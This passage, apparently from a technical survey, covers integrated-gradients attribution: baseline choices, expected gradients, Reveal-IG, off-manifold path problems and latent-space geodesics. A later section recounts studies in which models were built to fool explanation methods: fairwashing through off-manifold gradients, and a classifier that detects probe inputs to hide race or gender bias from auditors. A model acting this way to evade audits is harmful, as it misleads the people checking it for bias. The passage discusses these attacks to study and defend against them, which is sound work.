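IG already averages gradients over positions on the line, so the two averages combine into one expectation over random baselines and random positions:

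EGᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (∂F/∂xᵢ)(x′ + t(x − x′))], with x′ drawn from D and t uniform between 0 and 1

This form saves a lot of work. Computing m gradients for each of k baselines would take km evaluations, but one random position per baseline is enough for an unbiased estimate. Writing bⱼ for the j-th baseline drawn and tⱼ for its position,

EGᵢ ≈ (1/k) · Σⱼ (xᵢ − bⱼᵢ) · (∂F/∂xᵢ)(bⱼ + tⱼ(x − bⱼ))

The attributions add up to F(x) − E[F(x′)]. If D is the training data, they explain why the model's output for this input differs from its average output.

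Averaging attributions over several baselines can give a different result from using the average baseline. Take F = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), and suppose the data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), in equal numbers. The baseline (0, 0) gives attributions of (1/2, 1/2) and the baseline (1, 1) gives (0, 0), so expected gradients, which averages them, gives (1/4, 1/4). The mean baseline (0.5, 0.5) gives (3/8, 3/8). These attributions add up to 3/4, the difference between F(1, 1) = 1 and F(0.5, 0.5) = 1/4, but the point (0.5, 0.5) never occurs in the data.

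Random sampling converges more slowly than IG, as the same article reported for equal numbers of samples. IG's evenly spaced points typically leave an error proportional to 1/m, as in the ReLU example of the first section. The error of a random sample shrinks as 1/√k, so halving it takes four times as many draws. The more the attributions from individual baselines differ, the more draws the estimate needs.

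Expected gradients has a close relative in SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients. Suppose D is Gaussian noise centred on the input, so x′ = x + ε and x − x′ = −ε. The quantities that the two methods average are then

- expected gradients: −εᵢ · (∂F/∂xᵢ)(x + (1 − t)ε)
- SmoothGrad multiplied by the input: (xᵢ + εᵢ) · (∂F/∂xᵢ)(x + ε)

SmoothGrad always takes the gradient at the noisy end of the path and multiplies it by the noisy input instead of the displacement. The article suggests that its maps look smooth because independent noise breaks the correlation between neighbouring pixels, which stops the network from relying on any one of them. SmoothGrad's formula looks like that of expected gradients, but in a linear model SmoothGrad gives wᵢxᵢ on average, while expected gradients gives zero to every feature. Noise centred on the input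 is a poor reference distribution because it leaves a linear model's average output unchanged, so there is no difference to explain.

Training examples are the most natural choice for D. They are real inputs, though the points between them and the input may not be. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, found no consistent advantage for expected gradients over IG from a zero baseline on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They scored each method by its insertion test result minus its deletion test result. Expected gradients scored slightly higher with a ResNet-50 (0.085 against 0.080) and slightly lower with a vision transformer (0.149 against 0.164). For a network that predicts bicycle rentals, small changes to the input changed the attributions from expected gradients about six times as much as those from IG. Some of this instability may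 be sampling noise, because they used only 64 random baselines.

Expected gradients treats every baseline drawn as equally informative. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, instead give each baseline a weight:

WGᵢ = Σₖ wₖ · IGᵢ(x, bₖ), with wₖ proportional to 1/Dₖ

To find Dₖ, they compute IG from baseline bₖ, mask pixels in order of attribution, and count how many they have to mask before the model's score falls to a set fraction of its original value. A baseline whose ranking needs 100 masked pixels gets three times the weight of one that needs 300. A binary search keeps the number of extra model runs per baseline small. (The published pseudocode masks more pixels when the score is already too low, which looks like a slip.)

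The six baselines were black, white, the image's median colour, the average colour of its corners and two random images. Compared with equal weights, the weighted average improved deletion scores by 19% to 36% across seven networks. But baselines get more weight if they do well when pixels are masked in order of attribution, which is nearly what the deletion test measures. An overlap score that isn't used to set the weights improved less, by 6% to 19%. The attributions add up to F(x) minus a weighted average of the baseline outputs, and because the weights change from image to image, two photographs are no longer explained against the same reference.

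### Why this rather than that?

Sometimes the user wants to know why the network predicted one class rather than another, such as "fireboat" rather than "lighthouse". The baseline can then be an example of the other class, which Sarpong and Commey list as an option for counterfactual attribution. With a lighthouse photograph as the baseline and the fireboat score as the output, IG shows what raises the fireboat score between the two images. The difference between the fireboat and lighthouse scores is a better match for the user's question, because it also accounts for what lowers the lighthouse score. Since IG is linear, the attributions for this difference can be computed by subtracting the lighthouse attributions from the fireboat attributions.

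Real examples are easy to obtain and realistic by definition, but two photographs differ in much more than their class. If the lighthouse stands under a grey sky and the fireboat under a blue one, the sky can receive attribution too. A good contrast case resembles the input in everything irrelevant to the question, as the earlier scan of the same person does in *Brain-PACE*.

When no such example exists, a generative model can make one. Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, use a diffusion autoencoder, a model that compresses an image into a short code for its main content plus a noise map for fine detail. Their procedure has three steps:

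1. They make many small random changes to the code of one image, decode the results, and record the classifier's score and how different each image looks from the original.
2. They train a small network to predict both quantities from the code, and use its gradient to find a direction that flips the classification with little visible change.
3. They try several distances along this direction and keep the image with the best balance between the two.

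A direction found from one image flipped the classifier's decision across a whole dataset, so new images need only the third step. The edited image then serves as the baseline. Sobieski and Biecek build on an earlier method, MedXGAN. The MedXGAN paper argues that a plausible baseline avoids running the classifier on off-distribution images. MedXGAN also requires the classifier's output at the baseline to be about zero, so its baseline is as much a neutral case as a contrasting one.

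Generating a contrasting baseline requires a trained generator, and the result depends partly on what the generator has learned. If it adds grey hair whenever it makes a face look older, the hair will be part of the contrast whether or not the user wanted it. Martino and Tschiatschek mention an option that needs no generator: they can replace their uniform reference with a prediction that favours a chosen class, or one split equally between two classes. IG² builds a contrasting baseline and the path to it together. For language models, the contrast may be a masked or reworded prompt.

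Graphs leave less freedom in choosing a baseline. In a network of scientific papers linked by citations, for example, there is no half-way point between two papers. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Simpson, Millar and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses another node as the baseline and moves along the links, so the baseline and the intermediate points are all real data. The baseline is the node that is the most links away from the one being explained, with ties broken by an entropy score that favours well-connected routes. However, the most distant node isn't necessarily a meaningful contrast, and it may even belong to the same class as the node being explained.

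### Judging the baseline by the attribution it produces

Tangentially aligned IG chooses a baseline by placing a condition on the attribution, whereas the previous rules place conditions on the baseline or the model's output there. It builds on *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022), which proposes that attributions are more structured and explanatory the better they align with the data manifold. The tangent space at a point on the manifold is the set of directions in which a small step stays close to the manifold. For a handwritten digit, these directions include tilting it slightly but not adding static. Simpson and colleagues describe the method as constructing a baseline for which the attribution vector lies along the tangent space.

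An aligned attribution can come from a baseline unlike any real input. For example, let F = 2x₁ + 3x₂, with the input at (1, 1), and suppose that all real data lie on the line x₁ = x₂. The tangent direction is then (1, 1), so an aligned attribution gives both features the same credit. The realistic baseline (0, 0) gives (2, 3), which is not aligned. The baseline (−2, −1) gives (6, 6), which is perfectly aligned, but it doesn't lie on the line.

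In a linear model with no zero weights, a suitable baseline can produce any attribution. The baseline x′ᵢ = xᵢ − Aᵢ/wᵢ gives feature i the attribution Aᵢ, and completeness still holds. Choosing a baseline so that the attributions align with the data manifold therefore provides no evidence about the model. If a network relies on noise that people can't see, a faithful attribution should point away from the manifold, and a baseline chosen for alignment could hide that reliance. Simpson and colleagues write that alignment ensures meaningful explanations that highlight the object. That is a claim about what people find meaningful, and a user debugging a model may need an explanation that doesn't highlight the object. The method also requires an estimate of the manifold's tangent space, which is hard to obtain for natural images.

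### Replacing the moving input with a distribution

Murphy and Shrestha replace the single baseline with a broad probability distribution over inputs. Their method, Reveal-IG, gradually narrows this distribution onto the input being explained. As it narrows, the model's average output over the distribution, G = E[F(z)], changes, and Reveal-IG attributes these changes to the features.

For images, each colour value of each pixel has its own Gaussian distribution with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. On a scale where the data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, every pixel starts with μᵢ = 0 and σᵢ = 1. The mean then moves to the pixel's actual value while the standard deviation shrinks to 0.25. With ℓᵢ = log σᵢ², the attribution is

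aᵢ = ∫₀¹ [(∂G/∂μᵢ) · (dμᵢ/dt) + (∂G/∂ℓᵢ) · (dℓᵢ/dt)] dt

Reveal-IG moves a distribution along the path, so a feature gets credit both for moving to its value and for becoming more certain. The attributions add up to the average output at the end of the path minus the average at the start. Expected gradients also uses a distribution, but it samples baselines from it and follows a separate line from each one to the input.

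For tabular data, the method uses only feature values that occur in the training data. It first weights these values roughly by their overall frequencies, then shifts the weight towards values near the observed one. Because only the weights change, the method doesn't require the model's gradient, so it also works for decision trees.

A function of two features that is flat except for a small bump illustrates the benefit. The bump moves in a circle around the baseline, while the point being explained stays fixed far away. IG's attributions change sharply when the bump crosses the line from the baseline to that point. Reveal-IG's attributions change less because averaging over a wide area dilutes the bump.

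On the ImageNet photographs, they again scored methods by insertion minus deletion. One version ranks pixels by the size of their attribution and the other uses only positive attributions:

| Network and ranking | IG, zero baseline | Best rival | Reveal-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, by size | 0.080 | 0.199 (Blur-IG) | 0.196 |
| ResNet-50, positive only | 0.076 | 0.104 (Guided IG) | 0.234 |
| Vision transformer, by size | 0.164 | 0.366 (Blur-IG) | 0.377 |
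| Vision transformer, positive only | 0.209 | 0.269 (Blur-IG) | 0.495 |

Blur-IG and Guided IG are path methods that don't follow a straight line. Reveal-IG performs about as well as the best competing method when the sign of the attribution doesn't matter, and much better than the others when it does. It also scored highest on a test of whether the attributions of a random group of pixels predict the effect of removing them, but no method did well on this test. Reveal-IG's correlation was only 0.08, and the runner-up's was 0.04.

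Much of Reveal-IG's advantage comes from the noise left at the end of the path. Reducing the final standard deviation from 0.25 to 1/256 lowered the positive-only score for ResNet-50 from 0.234 to 0.124, which removes about 70% of the lead over IG. So Reveal-IG does best when it explains the average output for noisy copies of a photograph, which isn't quite the prediction the user asked about.

Reveal-IG had mixed results on three tabular datasets. KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, beat it on all three in a test of whether the signs of the attributions predict the direction of change. Reveal-IG's attributions were the most stable under small changes to the input on two of the datasets, and the second most stable on the third. Reveal-IG took 1.1 seconds per photograph with ResNet-50, about seven times as long as IG. On the bicycle data it took 1.5 seconds, compared with a few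 milliseconds at most for IG and KernelSHAP.

Reveal-IG's inputs can be unrealistic. Each pixel varies independently, so the early samples are random noise. In tabular data, each value is real but the combinations may be impossible, such as a house with one room and five bedrooms. Murphy and Shrestha acknowledge that they ignore correlations between features. Averaging makes the attributions depend less on the model's response to any one unrealistic input, but all the inputs in the average can be unrealistic.

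### The rules side by side

| Rule | Question answered | Realism of the baseline | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-zero score | Why this score rather than almost none? | Not required | One model run per candidate |
| Maximum entropy | Why this class rather than no preference? | Not required, and possibly an unnatural pattern | One search per model |
| Nearest boundary point | What separates this input from the nearest undecided case? | A blend of real inputs, in a region where data may be rare | Repeated searches with examples from both classes |
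| Expected gradients | Why this output rather than the average over the reference data? | Real, if the baselines are training examples | More gradient samples than IG for the same accuracy |
| Weighted IG | Why this output rather than a weighted average over a set of baselines? | Depends on the set; plain colours and noise in the tests | One IG run and one masking search per baseline |
| Contrast case | Why this rather than that? | Real, or as plausible as the generator can make it | Finding a close match or training a generator |
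| Tangentially aligned IG | None fixed in advance | Not guaranteed | An estimate of the manifold's tangent space |
| Reveal-IG | Why this average output near the input rather than the average over a broad distribution? | Static for images, recombined real values for tables | About 7 times IG for images, and up to about 1,000 times for tables |

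## Why do points along the path fall outside the data distribution, and what goes wrong there?

Points along the path can be unrealistic even when the baseline is realistic. Expected gradients can use a training photograph as the baseline, but halfway between a photograph of a lighthouse and one of a fireboat, each pixel is the average of the two, so the image looks like a double exposure.

### When a straight line stays among real data

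A region is convex if it contains every straight segment between its points. A disc is convex, but a ring is not, because the segment between two opposite points crosses the hole. IG's intermediate points would be realistic for every pair of realistic endpoints only if the region of realistic inputs were convex. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* calls this a "strange convexity assumption" to make about images, since blending two ordinary photos usually produces a double exposure rather than another ordinary photo.

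Text is even less convex, because a language model represents each word or word fragment as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and only a finite number of these lists correspond to real text. The point halfway between the embedding of "frost" and a baseline of zeros generally doesn't correspond to any word. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compares one of its own attribution methods for language models with a version that integrates along IG's path. Near the baseline, the inputs were far from the model's data and the gradients were large, so these points dominated the integral. At intermediate positions, the highest attribution often went to function words such as "and". The paper calls these words irrelevant based on their meaning, which doesn't prove that the model ignored them. It concludes that IG can work when the path stays within the data distribution but performs poorly for large language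 models.

Tabular data has a similar problem when its columns depend on each other. Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026), in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, study a network that detects Parkinson's disease from brain scans and genetic variants. A person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of each variant, and the network has embeddings only for these three values. A straight line between two people's genotypes passes through fractional counts, where the network has no output and therefore no gradient. The line has to run between embeddings instead, but it still passes through combinations that nobody in the study carries. Twenty variants allow 3²⁰ combinations, about 3.5 billion. Rounding each variant to a valid count doesn't solve this, because the resulting combination may still belong to no one.

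The simple weather model that Higgs and colleagues used shows the same thing with continuous data. Its state consists of three numbers, x, y and z, which change according to

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

These equations stay the same if x and y both change sign, so every state on one of the two lobes has a mirror image on the other. The midpoint between a state and its mirror image has x = y = 0. From there, x and y stay at zero and z shrinks towards zero. A system that keeps moving around the lobes therefore never visits these midpoints, although their x, y and z values are each ordinary on their own.

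Short segments are less likely than long ones to leave the data distribution, but they still can. *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026) takes the midpoint between a data point and its nearest neighbour in two artificial datasets of 25 Gaussian clusters each. The midpoints fall outside the data when the clusters are isolated, but not when they are connected.

### Midpoints in 10,000 dimensions

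High-dimensional data can have this problem without any visible gaps or lobes. In a standard Gaussian distribution with 10,000 dimensions, each draw consists of 10,000 independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared length of a draw is the sum of 10,000 squares that average 1 each, so the draw's length is about √10,000 = 100. The random variations in these squares largely cancel out, so the length has a standard deviation of only about 0.7. Nearly all draws therefore lie in a thin shell around the origin.

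Each coordinate of the midpoint between two independent draws is the average of two independent numbers and has variance 1/2, so the midpoint's length is about √5,000 ≈ 71. This is 29 less than the length of a typical draw, or about 41 standard deviations. The chance that a single draw would be this short is less than 1 in 10⁴¹⁹. The path leaves the shell long before the midpoint. A tenth of the way along, the point's length is already down to about 91, which is 13 standard deviations below that of a typical draw.

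A baseline of zeros, the mean of this distribution, is no better. The length of the vector then grows steadily from 0 to 100 along the path, and a point 90% of the way to the input is still 14 standard deviations too short.

The density of a Gaussian is highest at the origin, so the midpoint has a higher density than either of the two draws. But it is unlike any input the distribution produces, because the region near the origin has so little volume that draws almost never land there. The midpoint would therefore pass a realism test that checked only for high density.

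Real images are not Gaussian, so these numbers illustrate the geometry and don't measure how unrealistic any actual path is. In n dimensions the midpoint is about 0.41√n standard deviations too short, or about 41 when n is 10,000. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so a photograph with 10,000 pixels has far fewer than 10,000 independent ways to vary. With 100 independent dimensions, the midpoint would be about 4 standard deviations too short.

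The Gaussian case arises in practice in diffusion models, which generate images from Gaussian noise. *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation* (2023) optimises a series of points between two such noise inputs. Spacing the points too far apart led the path into low-likelihood regions and made the generated images worse. The paper reports better images from its paths than from straight lines or from arcs that follow the shell.

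### Bad baselines, bad paths and noisy gradients

Complaints about IG often run together an unrealistic baseline, unrealistic intermediate points and noisy gradients at realistic points. These problems have different remedies.

If the baseline is unrealistic, such as a patient with a blood sugar of 0, every continuous path from it starts with unrealistic inputs. Rerouting the path can't fix this, but a different baseline can.

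Intermediate points can be unrealistic even when both endpoints are real. Suppose that all real data lie on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1, and compare two models:

- F = x₂
- G = x₂ + 15x₁(1 − x₁² − x₂²)²

The extra term in G and its gradient are both zero on the circle, so F and G have the same outputs and gradients for all real data. With (1, 0) as the baseline and (0, 1) as the input, IG gives attributions of (0, 1) for F and (4, −3) for G. The difference comes entirely from the inside of the circle, where the straight line runs and no data exist. A path along the circle would give (0, 1) for both models.

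Gradients can also be noisy at real inputs, and changing the baseline or the path does not affect the gradients there. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* measured this on generated images of digits that lie on a known 10-dimensional manifold in a 1,024-dimensional space. For each image, it divided the length of the gradient's component along the manifold by the length of the whole gradient. This ratio averaged 0.31 for a network with over 99% test accuracy, compared with about 0.1 for a random direction. Only about a tenth of the gradient's squared length (0.31 squared) therefore lay along the manifold, even though every input was realistic. Remedies include averaging gradients and training the network differently.

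The problems can also make each other worse. *Denoising Diffusion Path* argues that earlier work looked for paths around noisy gradients but overlooked that the intermediate images often drift away from the training data, which adds to the noise. Martino and Tschiatschek's review of path methods likewise describes some that steer around unstable or saturated gradients and others that follow a learned data manifold. A path that avoids unstable or saturated gradients may still pass through images that look nothing like photographs.

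### What training leaves undetermined

Training adjusts a network until its outputs match the labels of the training examples. Away from those examples, the outputs depend on the network's architecture and training details, and there may be no correct output. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, make this last point about an ideal classifier that knows the true distribution of images in each class. When classes are equally common, it calculates the probability of "cat" at a given point by dividing the density of cat images there by the sum of the densities for all classes. Off the data manifold every density is zero, so the probability is 0/0, which is undefined.

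Training constrains a model's gradients even less than its outputs. The training examples show how the output should change from one realistic input to another, which constrains the gradient along the data manifold, but they don't constrain how the output changes when an input moves off the manifold. If the manifold has 10 dimensions and the input space has 1,024, the gradient is unconstrained in 1,014 directions at every point on the manifold.

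A model can also have almost exactly the right outputs everywhere but completely different gradients. Suppose F = x₁ + x₂ and we add the term 0.01 · sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)). This changes the output by at most 0.01 for any input. But where x₁ = x₂, the added term has a slope of 10 in x₁ and −10 in x₂. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), it changes IG's attributions from (1, 1) to (11, −9). They still sum to 2, so a completeness check would not detect the change. If all real data lay on the line x₁ = x₂, every point on this path would be realistic too. A trained network is unlikely to contain such a regular oscillation, but the example shows that accurate outputs alone do not limit the error in the gradients.

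### Same predictions, different explanations

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that someone could exploit this freedom deliberately. In their simplest example, a bank scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. To hide the discrimination, the bank adds a third feature, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income. The quantity 0.4 · income − tax is then zero for every real applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax.

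For an applicant whose gender and income are both coded as 1, IG with a baseline of zeros now gives 0.9 to gender, 400.1 to income and −400 to tax. Gender looks negligible, although it determines the decision as much as before. A careful auditor could add the income and tax attributions, get 0.1 and detect the manipulation. The dependencies between pixels in a photograph are much harder to work out.

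Anders and colleagues then proved a general version. For any classifier, there is another that agrees with it on the whole data manifold but whose gradients come close to any chosen target, with a mean squared error of at most d/D after rescaling. Here d is the dimension of the manifold and D is the dimension of the input space. For the digits above, this bound is 10/1,024, or about 0.01. The theorem covers the plain gradient, the gradient times the input and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. It doesn't cover IG, for which the evidence is experimental.

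The experiments used a copy of an image classifier, trained to match the original's outputs while making its explanations resemble a picture of the number 42. The images were handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. The explanations closely resembled the target, with a structural similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical, and this carried over to test images. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single altered network produced manipulated explanations for the plain gradient, the gradient times the input and IG, so comparing these methods would not have exposed the manipulation.

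As a defence, Anders and colleagues keep only the part of an explanation that lies along the manifold. Models with the same outputs on the data also have the same gradient along the manifold, and in the experiments the defence removed most of the manipulation. But it requires an estimate of the manifold, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10. The defence would also remove evidence that a network responds to changes that move an input off the manifold.

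Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, attacked LIME and KernelSHAP, which both rely on altered copies of the input. They noticed that these copies are easy to tell apart from real inputs, and trained a detector to do so. Their model passes real inputs to a classifier that decides by race or gender alone, and altered ones to a harmless classifier. In tests on records of criminal defendants, crime statistics for US communities and German loan applications, they report that the two methods no longer ranked race or gender as important, although the decisions on real people were as biased as before. *SHLIME* (2025), a later paper on foiling this attack, uses their results for the criminal defendants as its reference.

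Slack and colleagues did not test path methods. IG's intermediate points are also altered inputs, so a similar detector could probably recognise many of them. But completeness would make the attack harder to hide. If the harmless and biased classifiers gave different outputs for the person whose prediction is being explained, the output would change somewhere on the path as the model switched between them, and IG would have to assign that change to some features.

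Sarpong and Commey consider manipulation of attribution maps well documented. These attacks show that explanations can be made misleading deliberately, but not that ordinary networks have misleading explanations. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* gives an example without manipulation. It constructs a classification problem and a classifier with zero test error whose gradient lies along the data manifold for about half of the inputs and at right angles to it for the other half. A simulated two-layer network trained on such a problem behaved similarly. The problem is artificial, but it shows that good accuracy doesn't guarantee gradients that follow the data.

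### How networks differ off the manifold

Networks vary a great deal in how strongly they react to changes that move an input off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues call a model off-manifold robust if noise across the manifold changes its output little compared with noise in all directions. For small amounts of noise, this is the same as having a gradient that lies along the manifold. To see why, add Gaussian noise u with variance σ² to an input x. The output changes by about ∇F · u, so on average

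- noise in all directions gives a squared change of σ²‖∇F‖²
- noise across the manifold gives a squared change of σ²‖∇F_off‖², where ∇F_off is the part of the gradient across the manifold

The ratio of the two is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies across the manifold. For the digits, this share was roughly 90% in the standard network and about 54% after adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network.

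Srinivas and colleagues measured these reactions in ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with different strengths of regularisation, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. With little or no regularisation, noise across the manifold changed the output more than noise along it. Stronger regularisation steadily reduced the reaction to noise across the manifold, while the reaction to noise along it at first stayed about the same. With very strong regularisation, the networks also stopped reacting to changes along the manifold, and their accuracy dropped sharply.

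One suggested explanation is that a classifier has to respond to some changes along the data manifold, because these can turn one class into another, but responding to changes off the manifold doesn't improve its accuracy on the training data. A penalty on large gradients can therefore reduce the off-manifold responses without lowering accuracy.

With moderate regularisation, the gradients also most closely resembled the directions in which a diffusion model would change an image to make it more typical of its class. The resemblance was weaker with very little or very strong regularisation. So some of the noise blamed on IG's path may come from the network, and the same path can give a cleaner map for a network trained differently. But the noisy images in these experiments stayed fairly close to real ones, and a network that is robust near the data could still behave erratically at the midpoint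 of a long path.

### Is a dimmed photograph really so unusual?

For some baselines, the path may stay closer to the training data than the geometry suggests. With a black baseline, the intermediate points are darker copies of the photograph, and with a blurred baseline, they are slightly blurred copies. Cameras often produce dark and blurred pictures, and many training procedures add more through augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of the images. One augmentation technique, mixup, blends two images into a single training example, much like the double exposure of the lighthouse and the fireboat.

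The early saturation of Inception V4 partly supports this view, because it suggests that the network handles fairly dark copies much like ordinary photographs. But as the sine example showed, a sensible output doesn't guarantee a reliable gradient. Augmentation also covers only part of the path. If training darkened images by at most 40%, the first 60% of the path from a black baseline is darker than any augmented copy of the photograph, and Inception V4's score rose mostly in that early part.

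The harm therefore has to be measured for each model, which is a separate question from whether explanations should avoid unrealistic inputs at all, a point still in dispute. A useful check is whether the model relies on interactions between features, because without them the choice of path makes no difference and unrealistic combinations along it do no harm. Niwarthana and colleagues compared their Parkinson's network with an otherwise identical one that could only add up the effects of the genetic variants. The full network separated patients from healthy people better, with an area under the curve of 0.732 against 0.681, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that it uses interactions between variants, so the path can matter. They also report that the full network's gradients were large and variable in regions with no observed genotypes, where a straight path would collect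 much of its attribution.

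## Can a generative model keep the path close to real data?

A path can avoid unrealistic inputs only if we can tell which inputs are realistic. Generative models offer one way to do this, because they learn to produce new examples that resemble their training data. Most of the methods in this section use a model with an encoder E, which compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers called its code, and a decoder D, which turns a code back into an image. The latent space is the space of all possible codes. If every code decodes to a plausible image, then decoding any path through the latent space gives a path through plausible images.

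The previous section's example, in which all real data lie on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1, gives an ideal case. Let the code be a single number, the angle z, and let D(z) = (cos z, sin z). The baseline (1, 0) has the code 0 and the input (0, 1) has the code π/2. The code halfway between them, π/4, decodes to about (0.71, 0.71), which lies on the circle, while IG's midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), lies inside it.

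The usual choice for photographs is a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its training pulls the codes of real images towards a standard Gaussian distribution, which discourages large gaps between them. Some researchers have used a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

### Straight lines in latent space

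The simplest latent path is a straight line between the two codes. With z = E(x) and z′ = E(x′), the decoded path is

γ(t) = D(z′ + t(z − z′))

Jha and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, Enhanced IG, in 2020, with models of gene splicing as their case study. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) say in *Manifold Integrated Gradients* that it treats the data manifold as flat. According to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), Enhanced IG also uses nearest neighbours to avoid computing gradients at off-distribution points, but its path does not depend on the model being explained, so it can still cross regions where the gradients are large.

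MedXGAN's variant, latent IG, draws the line in the latent space of a GAN. Sobieski and Biecek give its formula, where x¹, …, xᵐ are the decoded images along the line:

LIGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(xᵏ)

This is the IG formula evaluated at different images. But IG can take the difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ out of the integral only because every feature changes at a constant rate along a straight line. Along a decoded curve, the rates vary, so completeness generally fails.

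For F = x₂² on the circle, the output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so the attributions should sum to 1. The gradient for x₂ is 2x₂, and its average over evenly spaced angles is 4/π. The latent IG formula therefore gives x₂ an attribution of 1.27, and adding steps doesn't bring it closer to 1. The error arises because x₂ changes slowly near the input, where the gradient is large, so too many of the evenly spaced samples fall there. Multiplying each gradient by the actual step from one decoded image to the next gives the correct value of 1.

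With actual steps, however, a feature can receive credit even if it has the same value in the baseline and the input. For example, let F = x₁x₂, and suppose the path is the upper half of the unit circle from (1, 0) to (−1, 0). Both x₂ and the output are 0 at each end, but x₂ rises to 1 and falls back along the way, and the attributions are (−π/2, π/2). Features can also rise and then fall along decoded paths, so the theorems about monotone paths from the first section don't cover them.

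Sobieski and Biecek combine latent IG with the diffusion autoencoder they use to generate baselines. Their generator needs no training specific to the classifier, whereas MedXGAN trains its GAN together with the classifier. The baseline keeps the photograph's noise map and differs only in the code for the main content, typically 512 numbers. Because a diffusion autoencoder reconstructs images very accurately, the path can end close to the real photograph. They tested the method on celebrity photographs and chest X-rays.

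### Shortest paths on the decoder's surface

Equal steps along a straight line in latent space can still change the image by different amounts. One step may barely alter it, while another changes the object shown. Zaher and colleagues therefore measure distance by how much the decoded image changes, and look for the shortest path under that measure, called a geodesic.

Let J(z) be the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix that states how each pixel responds to each number in the code. A small step dz in latent space changes the image by J(z)dz, and the squared length of this change is

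‖J(z)dz‖² = dzᵀ J(z)ᵀJ(z) dz = dzᵀ G(z) dz, with G(z) = J(z)ᵀJ(z)

The matrix G(z), called a Riemannian metric, converts steps in latent space into distances between images. For it to be a valid metric, every direction in latent space has to change the image at least a little, and the decoder has to be smooth. Zaher and colleagues chose the decoder's activation functions accordingly. The length of a latent path c(t) is then

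L = ∫₀¹ √(c′(t)ᵀ G(c(t)) c′(t)) dt

Many versions of the same path have the same length, because one can travel along it at any changing speed. It is easier to minimise the path's energy:

E = ½ ∫₀¹ c′(t)ᵀ G(c(t)) c′(t) dt

L² is at most 2E, and the two are equal only when the image changes at a constant rate. Minimising the energy therefore gives a shortest path with evenly spaced images.

In practice, the algorithm represents the path by codes z₀, …, z_T, with the two ends fixed. It begins with a straight line in latent space. The energy is then approximately

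E ≈ (T/2) · Σᵢ ‖D(zᵢ₊₁) − D(zᵢ)‖²

and its gradient with respect to an intermediate code is

∂E/∂zᵢ = −T · J(zᵢ)ᵀ (D(zᵢ₊₁) − 2D(zᵢ) + D(zᵢ₋₁))

Gradient descent shortens the path by moving each image towards the average of its two neighbours, as far as the decoder allows. The published formula lacks the minus sign needed for descent, so following it literally would make the path longer. The algorithm stops when the gradients have nearly stopped changing, or after 300 rounds. Manifold IG then sums the classifier's gradients along the decoded path, multiplied by the change in each pixel, so its attributions are complete for the path's own endpoints.

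The metric measures how much an image changes, not how likely the image is. Suppose the data still lie on the unit circle, but the decoder D(r, θ) = (r cos θ, r sin θ) can produce the whole plane from a radius and an angle. The straight line in latent space from (1, 0) to (1, π/2) keeps the radius at 1, so it follows the circle and has length 1.57. The geodesic is shorter, at 1.41, because it cuts straight across the disc through (0.5, 0.5), which is the same path IG takes. A geodesic can therefore pass through unrealistic images if the decoder can produce them, and with this decoder it strays farther from the data than the straight latent line does.

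### What the 2024 experiments explained

Zaher and colleagues tested Manifold IG on photographs of 37 pet breeds and 102 kinds of flowers. They trained VAEs on the photographs, then classifiers (VGG-16, ResNet-18 and InceptionV1) on the VAEs' reconstructions. VAEs reproduce plain images poorly, so the researchers also added solid black and solid white images to the VAEs' training data to give these usual baselines usable codes.

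This design removes the mismatch between the classifier and the decoded path, because the classifier learned from decoded images. However, the explained model isn't the one a user would normally have, so someone who wants to debug an existing classifier would have to either explain a retrained copy or accept the mismatch.

In one example, the area around a dog's nose appears first on the geodesic path, and the classifier's output rises gradually. On the straight path, the output rises early and then saturates. Manifold IG also scored much better on the numerical measures. One of these, infidelity, compares the drop in output after a random change to the photograph with the drop that the attributions predict. On the pets, infidelity (lower is better) was 7.65 for IG, 4.30 for IG averaged over noisy copies of the photograph, and 1.86 for Manifold IG. The methods ranked in the same order on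 the flowers.

Zaher and colleagues also tried attacks that alter a photograph imperceptibly so that IG's map imitates the map of another photograph. On the pet photographs, the structural similarity between the maps before and after the attack was 0.36 to 0.48 for IG and 0.86 to 0.91 for Manifold IG. But the attacks targeted IG, and they acknowledge that someone could design attacks against Manifold IG. They also attribute part of the robustness to the VAE, which removes noise from the images it encodes. If the encoder discards the alteration, the path ends at a cleaned-up version of the photograph. This makes the map more stable, but the classifier may have reacted to the alteration that the encoder removed.

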